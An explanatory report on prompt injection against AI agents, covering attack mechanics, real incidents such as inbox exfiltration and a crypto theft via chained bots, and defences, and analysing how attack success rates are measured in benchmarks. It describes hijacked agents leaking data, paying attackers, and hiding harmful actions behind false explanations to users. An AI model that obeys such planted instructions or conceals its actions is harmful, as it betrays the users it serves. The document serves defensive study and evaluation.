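# Residual risk from prompt injection in tool-using and browsing AI agents

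## What is prompt injection, and which agents are exposed to it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around large language models. An attacker writes instructions into material that the model will later process, such as a web page, an email or a code comment, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. An agent that follows a planted instruction can send the user's files to a stranger, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

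The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which people directly persuade a model to produce output that its developer forbids. In prompt injection attacks on agents, the user is the victim and the attacker may never interact with the system directly. Researchers often call this form "indirect" prompt injection.

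### One email from start to finish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the standard case, an attack through a user's inbox. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, for instance in white letters on a white background, for any AI system reading it to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The user does not notice the text and may not even open the email. Later, the user asks an agent to summarise the inbox. The model responds with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a function and its arguments, and the surrounding software runs the search and pastes the emails into the model's input. Colour only affects how text is displayed, so the model receives the white text like any other text. If the attack works, the model's next tool call forwards the messages, and the software executes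 it before the model writes the summary the user wanted.

The attacker doesn't need a particular target, because, as Anthropic points out, the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises one of them. The user may not find out about the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition designed to test this kind of concealment. In most of its scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. Many products show a log of tool calls, but the logs are long and few people can check them effectively.

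Researchers have carried out the inbox attack on a commercial product. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor published *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, which describes a flaw in the AI assistant of the email program Superhuman. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one malicious email caused the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical messages, to an online form the testers controlled. The assistant put the data in a web address that the user's browser loaded automatically. The testers hid their instructions in white text, but PromptArmor notes that visible text in an unopened email would also have worked. PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday night, and Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday.

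Criminals also use prompt injection. The security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). Early attacks could be direct commands planted in a Wikipedia article, but the most effective recent ones resemble the social engineering used to trick office staff, according to *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026). One email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 posed as a follow-up to a meeting the previous week and told the assistant that it had full authorisation to process employee records.

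### Why the email works

A language model receives a whole session as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. As *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains, a set of formatting rules called a chat template joins the user's requests, the model's earlier replies and the output of every tool into this sequence. Special tokens mark where each message starts and stops, and a role word at the start of the message gives its source: user, assistant or tool. Outsiders cannot insert a genuine special token, because the software converts a typed imitation into ordinary text. The input therefore contains the information about who wrote what, and a very small circuit inside the network could recover it.

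*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes the lack of a hard architectural boundary between trusted instructions and outside data, which pass through the same layers of the same model. Developers instead train models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", under which the user outranks the output of a tool. Following it is a learned tendency, and a model can learn it from the wrong cues. In ordinary training data, a user's message carries the user label and also sounds like something a user would write, so a model that relies on the sound does as well as one that relies on the label. The two cues conflict only when an attacker makes a web page sound like a user. Edelman and colleagues found that every model they tested relied on some mixture of unreliable cues like the sound of a message.

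In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the same failure inside the network. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity alone. They ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as "reasoning" with the correct labels, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as user text. The model's internal activity therefore reflected the style of these passages more than their labels. In a separate test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, 2% succeeded where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

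That makes confusion about where text came from a strong candidate for the cause, though perhaps not the only one. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found a role signal that they could still read from a model's internal state after changing the text's content and format. But they could not tell from the signal how to change what the agent did next. Whether an intervention worked depended on its depth in the network, its position in the text and the context. If that holds more widely, giving a model a clearer internal record of a text's source would not be enough unless its actions also depended on that record.

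### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack that exploits SQL, the language websites use to query their databases. If a site pastes a visitor's text directly into a query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and make the database execute it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the site sends the command with empty slots and supplies the visitor's text separately as values for those slots. The database then never executes the text as a command, whatever it contains.

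Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query that prevents SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads experienced security staff to expect an equivalent fix. A database already handles instructions and data differently, and the parameterised query enforces that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Special tokens can mark the boundary between instructions and data, but they only partly replace the query's slots, because the software guarantees that a marker is genuine while no component guarantees that the model's output will conform to it.

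David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C doubts that they can fully fix a language model, and advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. A language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The article bases its forecast on the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted databases without protecting them. It took a decade of breaches to bring in better defaults.

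### What an attacker can gain

Whether a hijacked agent can leak secrets depends on what its owner has connected to it. Willison names three conditions that together make data theft possible and calls them the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world

The inbox agent meets all three conditions through one account, since the mailbox is private, anyone can write to it, and it can send mail. Removing any one condition prevents the theft. The outside channel is easy to underestimate, because stolen text can also leave in the address of an image request or of a link that the user clicks. Users can assemble the trifecta by accident when they combine tools from different suppliers, even if each tool is harmless alone. OpenAI uses a similar two-part scheme from conventional security engineering: a "source" through which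 the attacker influences the system, and a "sink", an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

The trifecta describes only data theft. An attacker can do other kinds of damage without access to private data or a way to send data out, as long as the agent reads untrusted content and has a tool that can do harm. In one scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, a marketing email contains instructions for an agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Injected instructions can also make an agent destroy data if it is able to delete files.

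Attackers also use prompt injection to make agents send money. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes live sites, found by the security company Zscaler, with hidden text instructing agents to pay a small "license fee" in cryptocurrency. In Zscaler's sandbox, 4 of 26 models paid. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports a larger theft in May 2026. An attacker posted an encoded message on X, the chatbot Grok decoded it in a public reply, and a second bot treated the reply as an order and transferred about $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok's account. The developer said 80% had been returned.

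Compromised code may affect the most people, because one compromised release reaches everyone who installs it. Willison recounts how the makers of Cline, a coding tool, let an agent sort incoming bug reports. The researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in a report's title could start a chain of steps that gave an attacker the credentials for publishing new versions. The makers were slow to respond, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised release that installed an unwanted but otherwise harmless program.

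### Four surfaces

Developers test agents separately for each kind of environment, or surface, because the attacker's text enters each one at a different place. A tool-use agent works through defined functions for email, shopping, banking or medical records, and attackers put injections in fields that outsiders can fill, such as a message or a product review. A coding agent reads and changes a software project, so an injection can be in comments, configuration files or descriptions of proposed changes. It also runs commands and often has access to a command line, so an injection can cause many kinds of damage.

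Computer-use agents operate a graphical interface by looking at screenshots and moving a mouse. An attack on them can be visible on the screen, such as in an advertisement or a sidebar. Browsing agents visit websites and read them as page text or screenshots. Anthropic argued in November 2025 that browsing raises the risk for two reasons. Every page, embedded document and advertisement could carry an attack, and an attacker who gains influence over the browser can use it to fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

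### Four layers of defence

The first layer of defence is training. During reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, Anthropic places injections in simulated web pages and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to follow them. This protects the agent on every surface it uses. Ye and colleagues suspect that much of the gain is memorisation. A model can learn that requests for password files are suspicious without learning that a web page has no authority to request anything, and an attack in an unfamiliar form would then fool it.

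Prompt injection probes are detectors that inspect incoming content before the model acts on it. Attacks that read like normal business are hard to detect. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and reports that filters placed between the agent and the outside world usually miss fully developed attacks. Users also care whether an injection succeeds, while a probe only detects whether one is present. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* stresses that these are separate events, so a probe can flag an email that the model would have ignored.

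An action classifier reviews what an agent is about to do. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, auto mode combines probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Anthropic notes that an attack must get past both. This helps, but the two checks do not necessarily fail independently, since a plausible enough pretext might pass both. Willison distrusts any protection that relies on AI because its results are not deterministic.

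The last layer is a set of limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model: permissions, checks on the web addresses an agent may fetch, and sandboxes that cut a program off from the rest of the machine. These limits hold whatever text the model has read, as long as the rules have no gaps. David C wants designers to put most of their effort here, and endorses a principle from a discussion involving Willison: while a model processes a party's content, its privileges should drop to that party's.

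### Residual risk

Residual risk is the expected harm that remains with all of these safeguards in place. For any one kind of attack it is a product:

residual risk = exposure × chance of success × harm per success

Exposure is the number of injections the agent meets in a given period. As a hypothetical example, if an agent meets 50 a year and each has a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, the expected loss is $5,000 a year. A $500 spending cap would reduce that to $250 without making the model any harder to hijack. The total expected loss is the sum of the expected losses from every kind of attack.

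Training, probes and action classifiers all reduce the chance that an attack succeeds, if an attack blocked by the classifier counts as a failure. The success rates that developers publish measure this chance. External limits mainly reduce the harm, and some also reduce exposure. For example, an agent confined to a short list of approved sites meets fewer hostile pages. External limits can also make one goal, such as sending data to an unknown server, close to impossible while leaving others open. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, does this by restricting outgoing network requests. Willison welcomes it, and quotes OpenAI's warning that an injection in a web page or an uploaded file can still affect the accuracy of the answer. A restriction like this would make the inbox agent's private messages much harder to steal, but its summary could still be wrong.

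## What does an attack success rate measure?

To estimate the chance that an injection will work, developers attack their own agents many times and count the successes. They first build a set of scenarios, each with a task for the agent, a place where an outsider could write text, and a harmful action the attacker wants. An attempt is one run of one attack in one scenario. Developers usually report the result as a percentage called the attack success rate, but people use that name for several calculations, and the same test can yield 0.07% or 14% depending on the calculation.

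### Three ways to count

The attempt-level rate gives every attempt equal weight:

attempt-level rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

The scenario-level rate shows how many scenarios the attacker managed to break at all:

scenario-level rate = scenarios with at least one successful attempt ÷ all scenarios

Success within k attempts is the chance that an attacker with k tries succeeds at least once, averaged over the scenarios. Suppose testers recorded n attempts in a scenario and s of them succeeded. A common estimate is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from those n, include at least one success:

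success within k attempts, for one scenario = 1 − C(n − s, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance of drawing only failures. With k = 1, the formula gives s ÷ n, the share of attempts that succeeded. With k = n, it gives 1 for each scenario the attacker broke at least once and 0 for the rest. If all scenarios have the same number of attempts, averaging the results across scenarios therefore gives the attempt-level rate at k = 1 and the scenario-level rate at k = n. The estimate treats attempts as interchangeable, so it poorly fits an attacker who improves with practice.

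The same test can produce very different attack success rates, as Anthropic's test of Claude Fable 5.1 in computer use shows. The attacker had 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in total. Two attempts succeeded, each in a different scenario. The success rate is therefore 0.07% per attempt (2 ÷ 2,800) and 14% per scenario (2 ÷ 14). For an attacker with ten tries, the formula gives 5% in each of the two scenarios where an attempt succeeded and zero in the other twelve, which averages 0.7%.

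The choice of rate can change which model looks safer. In the same test, Claude Opus 5 had five successful attacks, all in one scenario. Its attempt-level rate of 0.18% was higher than Fable 5.1's, but its scenario-level rate of 7% was lower. Anthropic considers the difference in attempt-level rates too small to distinguish from noise.

The attempt-level rate suits an injection mailed to thousands of strangers, because the attacker gets one try at each inbox. The scenario-level rate is more informative for an organisation facing a persistent attacker, but it depends on how many attempts the testers made, so it means little unless that number is reported.

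Researchers use "attack success rate" to mean different things. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses the term for a share of scenarios. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on web pages, counts a case as a success if any attempt in it worked, and reports the rate for first attempts separately.

### What else a reader needs to know

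An attack success rate can depend more on the strength of the attacker than on the formula used to calculate it. Gray Swan, an AI security company, makes an automated attacker called Shade, and Anthropic published results for an older and a newer version on the same 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with its reasoning switched on, the older version succeeded in 0.3% of attempts and the newer one in 19%. Gray Swan had trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions have advantages that most criminals lack, because Gray Swan trains them on the test scenarios and they get 200 attempts at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers don't know their target system in this much detail, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

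Attackers also differ in how much they can learn from the target. A fixed test replays previously collected attacks, while an adaptive attacker revises each attack after seeing the target's response. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still fail against new ones. Some tests are only partly adaptive. For the coding test, Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged against the latest ones, so the attacker has adapted to the scenarios but not to the models being tested.

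How a model compares with others can depend on the test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for quick, repetitive work, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

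An attack success rate can describe a model alone or a product with all its defences. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a success rate of zero across 129 browser-agent scenarios for Claude Opus 5 with auto mode's probes and action classifier on. With those safeguards off and reasoning on, Anthropic recorded successful attacks in 3.7% of attempts and in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

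Definitions of success also vary. *AttackEval* (2026) counts an attack as successful once it gets past a filter, whether or not the model would then obey it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* requires the model to make a tool call that almost exactly matches a chosen one, in the turn right after the injection. Under that rule, an agent could count as having resisted even if it emailed the file the injection asked for to a different person, or obeyed one turn later.

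An agent can also do what the attacker wants without any attack. A paper that contains hidden instructions to praise it might have earned a good review anyway. *LongPIBench* (2026) therefore includes runs with no injection, and in one test on paper reviews the attacker's goal was met in 3% of these runs. For the related problem of jailbreaks, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends this kind of baseline, with as many tries as the attacker gets. It also advises researchers to record the version, instructions and success threshold of any model they use as a judge, although a judge's verdicts can be consistent and still wrong.

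Finally, a low rate can mean that the agent did not encounter the attack in some runs. If an agent opens the poisoned page in only half of the runs, and obeys the injection 10% of the time when it does, the measured rate is 5%. For its browser tests, Anthropic selects environments in which the model always encounters the injection, and a program in each environment checks whether the attack worked. The result is the chance of success once an agent has encountered an injection. This is the rate to use in the formula for residual risk, because the formula has a separate term for exposure.

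### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan hosted the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026. It ran for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes, and 464 participants attacked 13 models from nine developers. Gray Swan designed the 41 scenarios (18 for tool use, 15 for coding and 8 for computer use) with the UK AI Security Institute and several of the developers. The website replaced the models' names with random aliases so that reputation would not affect which ones people attacked. Most of the models ran without "thinking", the written reasoning a model can produce before it acts.

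Each scenario opened with a conversation in which an agent had already started a task. The participant could write an attack in one place, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code file. The agent then had one turn, which could include several tool calls. After reading the agent's response, the participant could revise the attack or submit it for judging.

Most scenarios had two judges. The tool judge was an ordinary program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for instance by comparing its tool call with the one the attacker wanted. The prompt judge was a language model that received the agent's final turn but not the injected text. It scored the turn from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the attack had to clear a threshold of 7 on each. Gray Swan chose the threshold based on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. Seven scenarios used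 only the tool judge and two used only the prompt judge.

An attack met the prompt judge's criteria only if the agent concealed it from the user and did not ask for confirmation before acting. Some scenarios also required a false explanation. In one, the agent had to run a destructive command and tell the user it was recommended maintenance.

After removing duplicates, Gray Swan counted 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, a rate of 3.2%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging, and dividing by submissions instead gives an overall rate of 12.8%. The rates are much higher when counted by scenario. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 (35%) of the 37 scenarios that remained after Gray Swan excluded four pilots, and they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model grew roughly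 in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

The concealment rule lowered these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those attempts also satisfied the prompt judge. For Opus 4.5, only 24% of harmful actions satisfied the judge, so its rate of harmful actions was about four times its published success rate. The published rate is useful for estimating how often an attack goes unnoticed. But a user may still lose money if an agent transfers it to a stranger and then admits it.

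Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing the injection, and they knew the exact action they had to provoke. A real attacker would need to find out which tools an agent has or how its mailbox identifies a message. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off any filters they normally run alongside their models.

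Other rules lowered the rates, so they are not a strict upper bound. Harmful actions that the agent disclosed usually did not count, and neither did working attacks that a participant never submitted. Participants also couldn't follow up on the agent's response within the same conversation. VentureBeat reports a test by the company Promptfoo in which jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% over several turns. Jailbreaks are different from prompt injections, but the gap suggests that a one-turn limit can greatly reduce the measured success rate. The competition's rates are probably too high for a typical attacker who sends one message blind, and they could be too low for a skilled attacker who can follow up.

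Anthropic, whose models had some of the lowest attack success rates, proposed the competition and made suggestions on its design. Gray Swan ran the competition and built the benchmark from it.

### From successful attacks to a benchmark

Repeating a competition for every new model is expensive, so Dziemian and colleagues turned the results into a fixed test. They sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of a model and a scenario, 2,679 in total, and replayed them against all 13 models and two others. They left out the computer-use attacks for models that can't process images.

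Attack success rates against the same models were higher on the benchmark than in the competition, rising from 0.5% to 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 8.5% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmark included only attacks that had already worked on at least one model, while the competition's rates counted every attempt, including failed ideas and first drafts.

Suppose 1,000 attacks on a model produce 10 successes, a rate of 1%. If the testers replay only those 10 against the same model and half work again, the rate is 50%. In the real data, many attacks also failed when Gray Swan repeated them on the model they had originally worked against, but at least half of these repeats succeeded even for the more robust Claude and GPT models.

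When replayed on the other models, the 44 benchmark attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that weaker models fall to simpler tricks.

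This explanation fits the pattern, but the transfer rates may be inflated because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others. Some attacks were certainly general. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Because transfer is uneven, a benchmark's attack success rates depend on which models its attacks came from. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from successes against Opus 4.5, so the benchmark consists mostly of attacks that worked on weaker models. If Gray Swan had kept only the 44 from Opus 4.5, every other model would have had an attack success rate of at least 44%.

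Gray Swan has since run new competitions and built new versions of the benchmark. The versions in Anthropic's system cards use a different selection rule from the one in March, favouring attacks that transfer well across models. Models that participants attacked directly usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, because people tailored the attacks to them. Anthropic now publishes results only for models that were not targeted in the competitions.

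### Claude Opus 5 in two system cards

Anthropic has published two sets of results for Claude Opus 5. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the chance of a success within 15 attempts was 2.0% in the Anthropic system card for Opus 5 itself, from July 2026. It was 4.8% in the Anthropic card for Fable 5.1, from September. The July version of the benchmark had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and the September version had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. (The March competition also had 37 scored scenarios, but they are a different set.)

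The tested system had also changed. Anthropic runs classifiers that block certain requests about cybersecurity and biology. When a request is blocked in its products, an older model can answer instead. The September tests included this fallback for the first time, so some of the answers used to calculate the 4.8% rate came from Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 5.5% on the July benchmark.

Evidence from two other models points towards the new attacks as the cause of the rise, despite this reason to suspect the fallback. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 Fable 5.1 runs that went to the fallback model (0.06%) and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled itself (0.07%). For Claude Fable 5, the rate was also slightly lower in the fallback runs than in the direct ones. If Opus 5 behaved in the same way, the added scenarios and attacks explain most of its increase, but the two headline figures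 alone aren't enough to establish the cause.

The September card also corrected an error in Gray Swan's earlier tests. Runs labeled "without thinking" had used adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how much to reason. A change to Anthropic's API had turned thinking on whenever a tester left the setting blank. The error affected the Claude 5 models in both the coding and computer-use tests.

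The table compares the two cards' results for Opus 5 without prompt injection probes. The first row gives the success rate within 15 attempts, and the others give the success rate per attempt.

| Test | July | September | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 2.0% | 4.8% | More scenarios and attacks; fallback |
| Coding, with thinking | 0.56% | 2.68% | Fallback |
| Coding, "without thinking" | 0.41% | 3.61% | Fallback; thinking now off |
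| Computer use, with thinking | 0.54% | 0.18% | Fallback |
| Computer use, "without thinking" | 0.39% | 3.57% | Fallback; thinking now off |
| Browser use, with thinking | 3.70% | 2.09% | 110 scenarios, down from 129; fallback |

The runs with thinking were always labelled correctly, so they help to separate the two changes. In coding, the rate with thinking rose almost fivefold, and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5, so the fallback probably accounts for much of the increase in both coding rows. In computer use, the rate with thinking fell while the rate without thinking rose ninefold, so the corrected setting is the more likely cause of that increase. The correction also lowered a rate in the coding test, where Claude Sonnet 5 had no fallback and its rate without thinking fell from 0.29% to 0.15%.

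The error could have misled a developer choosing settings. In the July figures, turning thinking off appeared to make no real difference to Opus 5. In the September figures, its attack success rate in computer use was about 20 times as high without thinking as with it.

Comparisons within one report avoid many of these problems. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later in September, it said the new model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in its system card. This is more informative than comparing a new percentage with one from July. Comparisons between companies need more care, even within one chart. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Claude models run without protections specific to prompt injection, while other developers' models run through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

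## How often do attacks succeed against current agents?

Published attack success rates for one recent model, Claude Fable 5.1, range from zero in a browser test with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on to 57% of attempts in a coding test with a specially trained attacker and no prompt injection probes. Anthropic published both figures in a September 2026 system card, which gives results for several surfaces with safeguards off and on. The company has since released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, so these results are for slightly older models.

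### Rates by surface

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against four Claude models, all with thinking on. Each cell gives the rate without safeguards, then the rate with them. The coding and computer-use tests used prompt injection probes as safeguards, and the browser test used auto mode, which adds an action classifier. Sonnet 5 is smaller than the other models.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
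|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older Shade attacker | 9.26% → 2.05% | 9.70% → 2.42% | 2.68% → 0.39% | 0.3% → 0.09% |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 56.87% → 12.80% | 86.87% → 34.09% | 90.93% → 18.21% | 19.47% → 15.76% |
| Computer use, Shade attacker | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2.50% → 1.93% | 0.18% → 0.18% | 2.25% → 1.46% |
| Browser use, reused attacks | 2.64% → 0% | 6.04% → 0.09% | 2.09% → 0% | 0.28% → 0% |

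For the browser test, Anthropic built 110 environments and allowed ten attempts in each. Professional red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, wrote the attacks while testing Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on newer models. Against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, in 10 environments. With auto mode on, none succeeded, but nobody had revised the attacks to beat Fable 5.1 or auto mode.

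Anthropic ran this test in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products. The 2.64% figure was measured without the probes, but Cowork always runs them, so no Cowork user has that setup. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all of them involved low-severity scenarios.

In computer use, the probes did not change the attack success rates for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, which were already very low. They lowered the rate for Sonnet 5 with thinking off from 4.86% to 1.04%.

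These results don't establish which surface is safest. Against the older Shade, Fable 5.1 did far worse in coding than in computer use. It did worse in computer use on the Gray Swan benchmark, which replays attacks from public competitions. The chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The results conflict partly because an older model answered most of the requests in the Shade coding test in place of Fable 5.1.

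None of these tests covers text that users paste into a conversation themselves, such as an email they want summarized. Pasted text arrives inside the user's own message, so the label that normally separates the user's words from outside content doesn't help. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 got worse at resisting instructions in such text, even though Anthropic found the model at least about as resistant as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test the company reported.

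### How rival models compare

The Gray Swan benchmark allows a rough comparison between companies. Fable 5.1's attack success rate was 0.1% for a single attempt, 0.7% within ten attempts and 1.0% within 15. The corresponding rates were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8% for Opus 5, and 0.6%, 4.9% and 6.5% for Fable 5. Among other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

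OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic published these figures. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, compared with 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra is probably real, although the two tests differed slightly. OpenAI's figure comes from 1,810 attacks and Anthropic's from 1,804. Gray Swan tested Claude without protections specific to prompt injection but tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, which would tend to favour Astra.

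Fable 5.1's rate is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. If Gray Swan ran every scenario equally often, five more successes in five other scenarios would have doubled the 15-attempt rate, adding about one percentage point. The rate would still be well below Astra's.

### What a stronger attacker changes

Gray Swan's attacker, Shade, combines automated search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human red-teamers. The search tries many variations of an attack and builds on the promising ones, and reinforcement learning rewards strategies that work. After training on the 40 coding scenarios, Shade makes 200 attempts at each, or 8,000 in total.

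The stronger attacker raised the unprotected rate for all four models. The rate rose about sixfold for Fable 5.1, about 34-fold for Opus 5 and about 65-fold for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much worse against the stronger one, so a developer choosing between them could reach opposite conclusions depending on which version of the test they used.

Probes stopped about 78% of the otherwise successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by either version of the Shade attacker, leaving success rates of 2.05% for the older version and 12.80% for the stronger one. Their effect differed more between the two when counted by scenario. The older Shade succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios with probes, compared with 31 without them. The stronger Shade, given 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded at least once in 36 with probes and 38 without.

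Probes helped Sonnet 5 much less, lowering the stronger Shade's attack success rate only from 19.47% to 15.76%. One possible reason is that Sonnet 5 already resisted the cruder attacks, which are also the easiest for probes to detect, so most of the attacks that succeeded were well disguised. If so, the benefits of training and probes overlap, and multiplying the share of attacks that gets past each one would make the combination look safer than it is.

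Anthropic regards the stronger Shade as a stress test because few real attackers have its advantages, but plans to use it as the main coding benchmark from now on.

### Defences that failed when the attacker adapted

Researchers had already shown that a weak attacker can make a poor defence look good. Anthropic's warning about fixed tests cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. They examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

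Some of the 12 defences added instructions or markings to the model's input, some retrained the model, and some filtered out suspicious text. Others used a hidden check, such as requiring the model to repeat a secret word, which it would fail to do if it followed an injection. Spotlighting, one of the 12, marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Its developers had reported attack success rates below 2%, but the adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 95% of the time.

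Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning, automated search, human red-teamers and gradient descent. Gradient descent changes the attack text step by step to make a chosen output more likely. It requires access to the model's internal values, so an attacker who can reach the model only through a company's service could not use it directly against that model. The other methods need only the model's responses.

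The paper tests defences one at a time, so its rates don't carry over to a product that combines several. Its main lesson for reading a system card is that a near-zero attack success rate is weak evidence of security unless someone who knew about the defence tried hard to beat it. Anthropic's browser result of 0 out of 110 doesn't meet that standard, because the attacks came from tests of an older model.

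### OpenAI's automated attackers

In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker that it had trained to hijack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker was a language model trained with reinforcement learning. It could test an injection on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the injection before making a final attempt. In one case, it planted an email containing an injection in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter.

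OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a later attacker that learned through self-play, in which opposing models improve by competing. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defending model fail, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they couldn't succeed by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI uses these attacks to train the models it releases, but keeps GPT-Red private.

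An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. The attack is direct, meaning that the user tries to override the developer's instructions. It succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The high success rate against GPT-5.1 fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models recognise their own reasoning largely by its style.

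OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a replica of the Gray Swan competition, with scenarios and goals that were not part of its training. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, whereas human red-teamers did so in 13%. This shows that an automated attacker can learn skills that work in unfamiliar scenarios. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts on either side, so the results don't show which attacker was better per attempt.

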